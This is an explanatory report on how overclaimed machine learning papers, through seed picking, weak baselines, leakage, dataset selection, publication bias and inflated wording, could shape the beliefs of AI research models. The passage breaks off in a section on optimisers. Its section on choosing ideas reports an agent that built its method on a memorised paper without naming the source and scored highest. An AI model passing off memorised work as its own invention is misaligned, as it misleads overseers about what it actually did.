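# Overclaimed machine learning papers as training data for research models

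## What an overclaimed paper is and why it matters to research models

Many machine learning papers introduce a technique and report how much better it performs than an existing one. An *overclaim* is a statement in such a paper that is stronger than the evidence supports. The reported gain may be larger than the real one, or the wording may be too broad, as when an abstract reports "better reasoning" but the experiments cover only one set of school mathematics questions.

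Human readers have always had to allow for exaggerated claims in papers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from the same papers during training, and researchers now use them to propose, choose, run and judge experiments. A language model used this way is a *research model*. The term covers two kinds of system that King (2026) distinguishes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*: assistants that support a scientist under close direction, and agents that plan and carry out a computational study over many steps. King expects automation to make science faster and more reproducible, but warns that it could also "automate error". This could happen, for example, if a research model has learned exaggerated claims about which methods work.

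### One claim and the ways it can fail

The invented sentence "method A beats the baseline by 1.2 points" is an example of a *method claim*, a statement that one technique does better than another on some task by some amount. The *baseline* is the existing method used for comparison. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compares how learning from data goes wrong in psychology and in machine learning, and describes claims of this form as typical of empirical machine learning papers. Such papers report how a new model performs on benchmarks, next to baselines that represent the previous best. A *benchmark* is a task made concrete by a dataset and a scoring rule.

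Suppose the benchmark has 2,000 questions. The baseline answers 1,666 of them correctly (83.3%) and A answers 1,690 (84.5%). Taken literally, the claim is that one trained copy of A, with particular settings, got 24 more questions right than one copy of the baseline. Hardly anyone reads it that narrowly. Someone deciding whether to use A will take it to mean that another run would give about the same gap, that the idea behind A causes the gap, and that the gap would appear on similar tasks. Hullman and colleagues argue that authors in both fields invite this wider reading, while leaving so much of their procedure undisclosed that the wider claim is often hard to refute. In the discussion under her 2021 blog post, *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, Jessica Hullman separates two readings of such a result. Authors may have shown that some model can be found that wins on this dataset,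 or that this type of model wins on this type of task, and evidence for the first can be very weak evidence for the second.

Suppose another group downloads the code for A, runs it, and finds a gap of 0.2 points. The group has failed to reproduce the original number, perhaps because that number came from a lucky run or depended on an undocumented setting.

Or let the 1.2 come back exactly, but with a catch: the authors tried fifty settings for A and only the default for the baseline. Given fifty settings of its own, the baseline climbs to 84.4% and the gap shrinks to 0.1. Every number in the paper was accurate, and A is still hardly worth adopting. (Hullman's post notes the incentive at work, since authors gain from tuning their own method and not its rival. How published gains come to exceed real ones is a subject of its own.)

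The gap may also survive both checks but vanish on a second dataset or on a model ten times larger. In that case, the sentence in the results section is still true, but the abstract's claim that A "improves question answering" is an overclaim.

Some failures of this kind are nobody's fault. Hullman and colleagues point out that empirical research means trying ideas that may work in some settings and not in others, so some failure is inevitable. But they ask readers to discount claims once the problems prove systematic.

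### Reproduction, re-evaluation and fraud

*Reproduction* means obtaining a paper's reported result again from the paper and whatever its authors released. Hullman and colleagues call this reproducibility when the software and data are the same, and replication when someone reimplements the method from its description. CORE-Bench tests AI systems on reproducibility, the narrower task. The system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

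A *re-evaluation* is more demanding than a reproduction. Researchers compare several published methods again under equal tuning, data and compute (the computing power spent on each). In the invented example, running the paper's code is a reproduction, and trying fifty settings for the baseline is a re-evaluation.

A result can pass the easier check and still be wrong. Hullman's post describes an investigation by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of political science papers that used machine learning to predict the outbreak of civil war. They found twelve that supplied code and data and tested their predictions on data set aside for testing. Four of the twelve claimed that a machine learning model beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the four analyses and got the same ranking of models every time. But they also found *leakage* in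 all four, meaning that information from the test data, or about the answer itself, had reached the models. In one paper, for instance, missing values had been filled in for the training and test data together, and 95% of the missing test values were filled in this way. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, machine learning beat logistic regression in only one of the four cases.

This case matters for language models because they learn mostly from text, and nobody could have discovered the errors from the text of the papers alone. Other papers then reused the wrongly completed data, which made the exaggerated result appear to have independent support. A person or model that judged the result by how many papers supported it would have become more confident without good reason.

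*Fraud* means that researchers invented or altered data, or knowingly misdescribed what they did. An overclaim needs no such intent, and a failed reproduction or re-evaluation is not by itself evidence of fraud. In the case of method A, the researchers may simply have known their own method better than the baseline. The distinction matters a great deal for blame but much less for a model that learns from the paper, because a false statement reads the same whether or not it was made in good faith.

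### How papers reach a model, and how to score what it believes

Developers first train a language model on a *pretraining corpus*, a very large body of text on which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The corpus includes papers from preprint servers and open journals, along with blog posts, code documentation and later papers that repeat their claims. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If a paper says "method A beats the baseline by 1.2", training makes the model more likely to predict "1.2" after "method A beats the baseline by". Nothing in this procedure checks whether A does beat the baseline. If twenty later papers copy the figure, the model trains on it twenty more times, even if nobody repeated the experiment.

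Experiments have to determine under what conditions such repetition turns into belief. *Model belief* here means what a model treats as true across its answers, reasoning and actions. Researchers measure it through the model's behaviour or the probabilities it states.

Stated probabilities have the advantage that one can score them. A model shows good *calibration* when its probabilities agree with frequencies, so that of the claims to which it gives 70%, about 70% hold. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, coded 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it does not:

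Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone asks a model about ten method claims, six of which would hold up in a re-evaluation. A model that accepts the papers' claims as stated gives each one 90%. It is off by 0.1 on the six good claims and by 0.9 on the four bad ones, so its score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. A more sceptical model gives every claim 60% and scores 0.24. It is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the claims because it gives them all the same probability. A third model gives 80% to five claims, four of which hold up, and 40% to the other five, two of which hold up. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.20 because it can partly tell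 the good claims from the bad.

The difference between those last two models matters for what follows. A flat discount would repair most of the damage if every paper exaggerated by the same proportion, and the ranking of methods would still be correct. But if some methods attract far more exaggeration than others, the ranking is wrong and a flat discount can't fix it.

### Where prior beliefs act in research

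A model's prior beliefs about a problem are those it holds before running any experiments on it. They matter most when the model can run only a few experiments, since a model that can test ten ideas in an afternoon will soon find out which of its beliefs were wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, uses a scheme from the nonprofit Epoch AI to divide research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Beliefs about methods have the most influence in the decide and design phases, before there are any results, and they matter again during analysis, when someone has to judge whether a result is good.

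The clearest case is the choice of which idea to try. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an experiment in which Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a technique for improving an already pretrained model. The experiment compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and the first two models tested had never seen the SDPO paper, but some newer models probably had seen it in training. One of these, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, built its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO without mentioning the source, and even searched the starting code for the name. It got the highest score, which Owen and Bye attribute mostly to memorisation. In effect, the model took its research direction from a paper in its training data. SDPO was a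 sound choice by the experiment's own standard. Owen and Bye did not test how an agent uses its memory of an overclaimed paper, but such a paper could probably influence the choice of idea in the same way.

People also use models for this step. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring research directions often asked it to propose what to investigate. Those with a specific question in mind usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it, and a belief about what works can affect the outcome there too.

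Overclaiming also affects *which baseline to trust*. Suppose method A's real gain is 0.2 points, so it reaches 83.5%, not the published 84.5%. A research model then tries a new idea and gets 84.0%, a real improvement of half a point over A. If the model compares this result with the published figure, it will discard the idea.

A model's prior belief in a method also affects when it gives up on it. Another of the newer models that Epoch AI tested, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, began to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several negative experiments. A failed run could mean that the method is useless or that the implementation has a bug, and which looks more likely depends partly on the model's prior belief. As a rough example, if a failed run is twice as likely when the method is useless as when it works, three independent failures divide the odds that it works by eight. A model that started out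 90% confident in the method would still be at 53% and may well carry on, while one that started at 60% would be down to 16% and should probably quit. The confident model wastes its budget if the method is overclaimed, and the sceptical one gives up too early if the method is good but hard to implement.

Decisions of this kind come up constantly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes day-to-day research as largely a series of choices about what to do next. It reports an internal experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

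### How much research work models lead

The best current figure for the share of AI research and development that AI performs is a developer's estimate of its own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes this share as one of three measures. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August. AI collaborated on more than 90% of that work and did none of it fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL.

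The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and models carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated them on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, a model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. The share that Claude led was under 1% in February. The exact percentage should be treated with some caution because Anthropic's own model did the rating. The direction of change is much less doubtful, because OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day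 of human work.

It is harder to say how much of this involves beliefs about methods. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that AI moves from collaborating to leading when it makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. In OpenAI's account, however, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and people still judged which ideas and results to pursue. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering unaided but made no substantial progress on the questions. The share of tasks that models lead is therefore a poor proxy for their share of the judgement, which is probably smaller.

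Even a modest share matters. Human researchers hold different mistaken beliefs, so a laboratory of them will try different things. Narayanan, commenting on Anthropic's figure, warned that ideas grow more alike when everyone uses the same or similar models. Reuters reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If many of them ran on the same model, those agents would share any mistaken belief about a method.

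### The links between a paper and a research decision

No published experiment appears to have trained otherwise identical models on machine learning literature with different amounts of overclaiming and then compared the research they do. Each step from overclaimed papers to a model's research therefore needs its own evidence. This includes evidence on how much published gains exceed real ones and why, what people found when they reran published experiments, what AI agents have found since, and whether papers written with language models make the record better or worse. Other studies would need to show whether a model that meets the same claim many times in training comes to treat it as true or learns which sources to discount, what models now believe about which methods work, and how to test those beliefs. If the beliefs are wrong, developers could remove papers, label or rewrite them,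 add the missing negative results, or train models on the outcomes of real experiments, but they would need to know which of these would help and how much each would cost.

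## How published gains come out larger than real ones

A reported gain can grow at several points between the first training run and the finished abstract, usually without anyone inventing data. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) list 44 practices that can undermine a reported result, and judge that researchers could plausibly commit more than half of them by accident. They partly blame the publication process, in which inventors evaluate their own methods and negative results are rarely published. They give examples but don't estimate how common each practice is. Other researchers have measured how often some of the causes occur or how much they inflate results.

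### The best of many runs

A random *seed* determines a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data, so the same method trained with two seeds gets slightly different scores. Suppose method A is no better than the baseline, and the scores of both vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Researchers train A ten times, report the highest score and compare it with a single run of the baseline.

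To find the expected gap, write each score as the common average plus 0.5 × z, where z follows the standard normal distribution. Any of the n runs can be the highest. The probability density of a run at x is φ(x), and the other n − 1 runs all fall below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where Φ is the cumulative probability. The expected value of the highest z is therefore

E(n) = n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

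By symmetry, this is half the expected distance between the highest and lowest runs (Cook, *Order statistics for normal distributions*, 2022). For ten runs, that distance is 3.078 standard deviations (table in Cook, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, 2026), so E(10) is about 1.54. The single baseline run has an expected z of zero, so the expected gap is 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77 points even if A has no advantage. If A had a real gain of 0.2 points, the average reported gain would be 0.97 points.

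With no true difference, each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest, so A would also win ten out of eleven comparisons on average. Each extra run adds less to the expected gap, which is 0.58 points for the best of five runs and 1.25 for the best of a hundred. The bias disappears if the authors report A's average, or if they also run the baseline ten times and compare the best run of each.

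The figure of 0.5 points is an assumption, and real variation can be much larger. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes tests of nine models on mathematics problems, with 20 seeds each. The models were already trained, so the seed affected only how they generated their answers, yet scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on two competition sets with only 30 and 40 questions, where one more correct answer adds about three points. With a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten runs would beat an equally good rival's single run by 7.7 points on average.

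Retraining a model also adds variation to its score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training recipes on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, for which the usual margin of error is ±3.4 points. That margin reflects only which questions are in the benchmark. When the team retrained a model and changed only the seed, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. The team acknowledged that it had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to resolve.

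Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this inflation on 2,047 datasets of ordinary tables. Reporting the best of ten random seeds instead of the mean added an average of 0.045 to AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In a separate experiment with random forests, which average many decision trees, the increase was 0.016 for ten seeds and 0.026 for a hundred. It was zero for logistic regression, which gives the same answer whatever the seed. The effect shrank with more data, from 0.137 with 50 rows to 0.005 with 10,000. For tables, then, choosing the best seed mostly inflates results on small datasets. Roth did not test text or images.

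Chance can mislead even authors who run each method only once. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a selective conference on medical imaging. More than 80% claimed that their new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of the papers on classifying images and 10% of the papers on outlining structures in images tested for statistical significance. In the classification papers, the median lead was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical lead amounted to five images.

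Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated, for each paper, the probability that the winning method was really no better than the runner-up. It exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the others. That threshold is strict, since a claim with a 6% chance of being wrong is still very likely right. More worryingly, the probability exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers. The estimates depend on how often two methods get the same images right. Papers seldom report this, so the team had to infer it from other datasets, but the conclusion held when they varied the assumption. The estimates also left out differences between training runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds these differences to the calculation and finds that the probability of a false claim rises sharply.

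### Unequal tuning

When authors try fifty settings for their own method and only the default for the baseline, as in the earlier example, their best test score rises partly because some settings are better and partly because some runs are lucky. The gain from luck is the kind of inflation just calculated. The rest of the gain is real, but it comes from tuning.

Roth's data help separate luck from the effect of tuning. Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score added 0.040 AUC over choosing one at random, about as much as choosing the best of ten seeds. But with 10,000 rows, where the seed effect had almost disappeared, choosing among configurations still added 0.039. Roth attributes this remaining gain to real differences between configurations. A larger test set can therefore remove most of the luck from a comparison, but it can't correct for an untuned baseline.

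Leech and colleagues distinguish *baseline nerfing*, in which researchers choose a strong competitor but tune it too little, from *baseline hacking*, in which they choose a weak competitor. Their examples include product launches by large companies. Anthropic compared Claude 3 with GPT-4 even though the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available. On school mathematics problems, Google compared a Gemini score based on a majority vote over 32 attempts per problem with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without voting.

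Weak baselines can dominate a whole subfield. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) summarises a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In 93% of the articles, the authors claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. Some of the new methods might have beaten a strong baseline too, but these comparisons can't show whether they would have.

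Equal treatment of two methods is hard to define. Leech and colleagues say that researchers should tune both methods "a similar amount", but admit that this is difficult in practice. Fifty trials may be plenty for a method with two settings but far too few for one with ten. Even giving two language models the same prompt can favour one of them, because the prompt may suit that model better.

### Leakage of test data into training

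The test score is meant to show how a method does on data it has not seen. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, looked for published reviews that had found failures of this separation. They found 22 such reviews from 17 fields, which together identified at least 294 affected papers. They sort the errors into eight types:

| Type of leakage | What goes wrong |
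|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on the data they trained it on |
| Joint preprocessing | They fill in missing values or rebalance the data before splitting off the test set |
| Joint feature selection | They choose the input variables that predict best in all the data, test set included |
| Duplicates | The same record occurs in the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate features | An input gives the answer away, as when a model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood pressure drugs |
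| Temporal leakage | The model trains on data from after the events it has to predict |
| Non-independence | Training and test data come from the same people, such as different images of one patient |
| Sampling bias | The test set leaves out part of the population, such as borderline cases of autism |

Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound, since most of the reviews checked the text of papers but not the code. By May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Neither figure shows the share of all papers that have leakage, because the list contains only reviews that found problems. Within those reviews, the share ranged from 18 of 122 papers in one review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

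Leakage can account for all of a claimed advantage. Of the four civil war papers described earlier, three used the same dataset, in which missing values had been filled in incorrectly, and the fourth used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After the corrections, only one complex model still outperformed logistic regression, and the difference was not substantive.

Other leaks barely matter. Roth ran a correct and a leaky version of the same analysis on each dataset and found that rescaling the variables on all the data, which textbooks commonly warn against, changed AUC by almost nothing. Encoding categories without using the answers was just as harmless, but an encoding that used them added 0.021. Copies of test rows in the training data inflated scores much more, especially for flexible models that can memorise individual cases. The number of papers with leakage is therefore a poor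 guide to how much scores are inflated. The separate effects can't be added up either, because combining four leaks usually inflated the score by less than their sum.

Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed research that uses machine learning to study something else, such as disease or war, and left out research on machine learning methods. Evidence about benchmark questions that end up in a model's training data is more relevant to claims about methods. Leech and colleagues cite a study in which removing this contamination cut the score of Pythia-12B, an open language model, by 57% on the programming benchmark HumanEval. They also report that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a standard image benchmark, have near-duplicates in its training set. Contamination distorts a comparison between two methods if only one of them has seen the answers or if one is better at memorising, but it need not do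 so if both start from the same contaminated model.

### Choosing favourable benchmarks

Even with honest runs, equal tuning and clean data, authors still decide which results to show. Suppose a worthless method is equally likely to land slightly above or slightly below the baseline on each of 20 independent datasets. It has an over 99% chance of coming out ahead on at least five, and a paper that reported only five of those would show it beating the baseline on every dataset.

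*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection of datasets for classifying sequences of measurements, shows how selecting datasets can make a poor method look good. The archive's curators invented a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every sequence and compares the rest in the ordinary way. It clearly beat the baseline on twenty datasets they chose, but performed poorly on the archive as a whole. They add that an outsider can rarely tell whether researchers chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

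A choice of datasets can mislead even if it isn't dishonest. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) defines cherry-picking as any selection of a few unrepresentative datasets, deliberate or random, and reports that it can distort the apparent ranking of forecasting models even as the number of datasets grows. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 28 studies on choosing input variables, found that each study used between 2 and 19 datasets. Only four of the studies included a difficult cancer dataset with nine classes. Authors avoiding hard tests could explain this pattern, but so could authors copying the choices of earlier papers.

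Researchers can also be selective within a benchmark. Leech and colleagues mention authors who report only an easy subset, and others who pick whichever evaluation software gives the best score. The language model Llama-65B, for example, scored about 30% lower on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, under one widely used program than under two others, because the programs formatted the questions slightly differently.

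Averages over many tasks are safer evidence than results on a handful of datasets, but they can still mislead. *Position* (Oh, 2026) compared up to 20 leading models on each of ten public leaderboards, two at a time. It checked whether the leader's advantage was more than trivial relative to its variation across tasks, whether the leader won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether its lead would survive the removal of any set of up to a fifth of the tasks. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one check. On the MMLU leaderboard, failures were most frequent among the top ten models, where authors are most likely to announce a new record, and the failure rate hardly changed as the number of tasks rose from 7 to 57. A leader that fails a check may still be better on average, but the results don't support the broader claim that it is simply the better model.

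### Publication selection

Selection continues after the experiments end, because authors are more likely to write up favourable results and reviewers are more likely to accept them. This is called *publication selection*. Leech and colleagues note that it could give a misleading picture of a field even if every paper in it were flawless.

Its effect depends on how many of the ideas that researchers test are any good. As *Dead Science Walking* (2026) recounts, Ioannidis argued in 2005 that many published findings would be false under plausible assumptions about this share, about statistical power and about researchers' freedom in analysing their data. In its simplest form, the share of positive findings that are true is

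(power × prior) / (power × prior + false positive rate × (1 − prior))

The *prior* is the share of tested ideas that really work, *power* is the chance that an experiment detects an idea that works, and the *false positive rate* is the chance that an idea that doesn't work appears to. If 1,000 ideas are tested with a prior of 0.2, a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, then 160 of the 200 ideas that work give a positive result, and so do 160 of the 800 that don't. Half of the positive results are therefore false. If only positive results are published, half of the literature is false, even though four out of five experiments gave the right answer.

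The causes described earlier raise the false positive rate. At a rate of 0.05, 80% of positive findings in this example are true. But if authors compare the best of ten runs with one baseline run and count any lead as a success, a useless method appears to succeed ten times out of eleven. Then, even if experiments never miss a good idea, only about 22% of positive findings are true, hardly more than the 20% of ideas that were good to begin with. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the prior for machine learning as a whole.

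Selection also exaggerates the size of real gains. Suppose a method truly improves on its baseline by 0.5 points, each is run once, and both scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs. If results are published only when the measured gap exceeds one point, about a quarter of such experiments would be published, and their average gap would be 1.4 points, even if every author reported the measured numbers honestly.

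There is good evidence for publication selection in other sciences. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues of 152 standard psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the outcome. The share of positive results was 96% in the standard papers and 44% in the Registered Reports. Some of that difference might come from researchers choosing the special format for ideas they already doubt, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. The evidence for machine learning is less direct. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that negative results were missing from the 82 articles they reviewed because researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. The high rate of claimed wins in the MICCAI papers fits the same explanation, though authors also drop or repair weak methods before writing anything.

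In the example, a language model would train on 320 successes and no failures, because the other 680 experiments were never published. No weighting of the published papers can add the missing failures to the training data.

### Wording that exceeds the result

When researchers write the abstract, their results are already fixed, but the wording can still exaggerate them. Oh reports that the share of papers with "state-of-the-art" in the abstract often exceeds 30% at major AI conferences, and argues that readers take the phrase to mean more than a higher average.

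James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, tried to measure how far papers' wording goes beyond their evidence. They used 872 papers submitted to the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, chosen because each paper's reviewers had all given it the same overall score. Eight language models voted on which sentences in each abstract and introduction stated the paper's own findings, which produced 10,641 claims. The models then searched the rest of the paper for passages, tables and figures that supported each claim. Each model scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once from the paper alone and again after reading each peer review. Reading the reviews raised the scores by 0.028 on average.

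To check the scores, two evaluators with doctoral-level training each rated 30 claims on a five-point scale. Agreement between the automatic scores and the human ratings was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is respectable for such a subjective judgement, but 30 claims per evaluator is a small sample for validating more than ten thousand. James and colleagues also trained smaller models to predict the scores. The best of these reached an agreement of 0.58 on a comparable scale, up from 0.32 before training. This shows that a model can learn to predict the eight-model panel's judgements, but it is weaker evidence that those judgements were right.

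Small changes in wording changed the score a lot. The team wrote several versions of a published claim about how sentence representations shift during training, keeping the evidence the same. A version that began "our observations suggest" and described the shift as one of several processes scored 0.1. One with the words "formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper had measurements but no proof. Across the dataset, claims that were more overstated contained more words of certainty and completeness, such as "will", "guaranteed" and "fully", and slightly fewer words that point to evidence, such as "show" and "demonstrate".

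RIGOURATE compares a claim only with the paper that contains it, so it can check the claim's wording but can't certify the experiments behind it. If a paper reports a gain of 0.77 points that came entirely from picking the best of ten runs, the sentence "A improves accuracy by 0.77 points" matches the paper's table and should get a good score.

Before anyone tried to score the field's writing, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described four faults in it, with examples from leading researchers and from their own papers. The first was speculation presented as explanation. The inventors of batch normalisation, a popular training technique, said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", which they never defined precisely, and a later paper cited the idea as "well-known" although other work had cast doubt on it. The second was failure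 to identify where a gain came from, as when authors credited new network designs with improvements that came from better tuning. The third was mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies, and the fourth was misleading language, such as "dermatologist-level" for a classifier tested on a much narrower task than dermatologists perform.

Lipton and Steinhardt only speculated that the patterns were becoming more common, and they stressed that standards had improved in some respects, such as reproducibility. The batch normalisation example is still important for language models, because an overclaim about *why* a method works has no number that a later experiment could correct, and it may affect which variations of the method a reader thinks are worth trying.

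### The opposite error

Researchers who distrust success stories can go too far. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Bowman argues that work on language technology often made systems look weaker than they were, partly in reaction to hype. A well-known 2017 paper had shown that a few added sentences could fool the reading comprehension systems of the time. The best of those systems scored 39 on the harder of the paper's two test sets, and by 2019 a newer system scored 69. Later authors kept citing the 2017 result as true of "current" systems.

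The delay between a model's release and its analysis makes this worse. Bowman sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019. Five studied only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96%. Some test sets also consist entirely of questions chosen because a particular model got them wrong. Such a set can be useful, but a low score on it is weak evidence of a model's general ability.

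Bowman accepts that hype is a problem, but worries that false pessimism makes researchers less credible to people who can see that the systems work, and leaves society less prepared for better ones. Underclaiming can also distort beliefs about methods, since a paper with a badly tuned baseline overclaims for the new method and underclaims for the old one. Discounting every result doesn't fix this, because a reader who halves every reported gain may be about right on the inflated ones but will underrate the methods of authors who averaged their runs and tuned both the new method and the baseline.

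## What happened when researchers re-ran published experiments

Running the experiments again is the surest way to find out whether a published gain is inflated. A reproduction effort's success rate depends largely on how well papers describe their experiments and how much time people spend reproducing them, while a re-evaluation measures how much of a claimed gain remains in a fair comparison.

### Reproducing individual papers

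Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers from scratch and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and each proposed at least one new method. Raff wanted to know whether a paper alone contains enough information to implement its method, so he excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding.

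A paper counted as reproduced if Raff's own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. When a paper ranked its method against others, at least 90% of the rankings had to match. Very large speedups only had to be of the same order of magnitude, so a measured 300-fold speedup would confirm a claim of 700-fold. This tolerance is reasonable in a study of whether descriptions are complete, but a claimed speedup could be more than twice the measured one and still count as confirmed.

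Raff's 63.5% success rate covers only his own attempts at papers he chose out of personal interest, many of them for a software library he was writing. He began with well-known algorithms that others had already reimplemented and explained in lecture notes, which probably raised the success rate. On the other hand, he was not an expert in every topic, and he never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster.

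The failures are weak evidence of overclaiming. Raff did not record the reasons at the time, but recalled unclear notation, missing steps and unreported settings, and rarely suspected that a result was false. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, point out that authors may have been more willing to help if they knew that their results would hold up. They leave open whether the field has a reproduction problem or just a reporting problem. Time also matters, since one of Raff's successes took four and a half years of intermittent work.

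A challenge based on papers submitted to the 2018 ICLR conference produced a much lower figure. Jessica Hullman reports in a blog post that participants examined 95 papers, and 32.7% of their attempts reproduced most of the work in the paper. According to the organisers' page, McGill University's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge*, participants chose their own papers from the submissions before the conference had decided which to accept. Many were students, because the organisers encouraged teachers of graduate courses to use the challenge as a final project. Participants could use the authors' code if it was available, and could test only the baseline if the new method needed too much computing power. They had about ten weeks from the announcement to the suggested deadline, and students initially got roughly $50 of computing credit.

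The organisers asked for reports on which parts of a paper could be reproduced and what resources that took, and explicitly did not want a simple pass or fail. The 32.7% figure therefore summarises reports written for a different purpose. A student who ran out of time or credit could fail to reproduce a sound paper.

Raff's 63.5% and the students' 32.7% were measured under different conditions, so the gap isn't evidence of a decline. Raff had years but no access to the code, while the students had weeks and could often use it. Raff also found no relationship between a paper's year of publication and his success in reproducing it. Both figures are now out of date, since they cover papers written by early 2018 at the latest, and AI agents can now rerun most released code.

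The editorials for two later rounds of the challenge don't give a success rate. In the 2019 round, 90 teams took part but only 26 submitted reports (Pineau, Sinha and colleagues, 2019, *ICLR Reproducibility Challenge 2019*). If teams tended to give up when a reproduction was going badly, the reports would make the papers look more reproducible than they were. *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* (Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues, 2023) describes a round with 74 reports on papers from leading conferences. Participants again chose the papers.

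### Why a reproducible gain can still be inflated

As with method A, a gain can be reproduced exactly and still depend on a weak baseline. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) studies how to measure automatic improvements to software that runs language models. In one example, an automated search produced a small program that ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive starting version, but only 2.03 times as fast as a fair baseline. Anyone with the code could reproduce either ratio. A speedup published by the company Sakana AI likewise fell from 3.13 to 1.49 after a fairer comparison, although the code had not changed.

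*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 re-evaluation of metric learning, which trains models to place similar items close together. The re-evaluation found that papers had also changed things other than the proposed method, such as the optimiser or the network's layers, which made the method's effect look larger than it was. Re-running the original experiments would have confirmed their results without revealing that these other changes caused some of the improvement. Pineau and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2018 in which new methods often did no better than old ones once researchers searched more thoroughly for good settings.

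### Faster optimisers for language models

An *optimiser* is the rule for changing a model's internal numbers at each training step. AdamW has been the standard optimiser for language models for years, though papers have claimed that at least ten alternatives train models 1.4 to 3 times as fast. Pretraining accounts for most of the cost of a large model, so a twofold speedup would save a lot of money, but few developers had switched by 2025.

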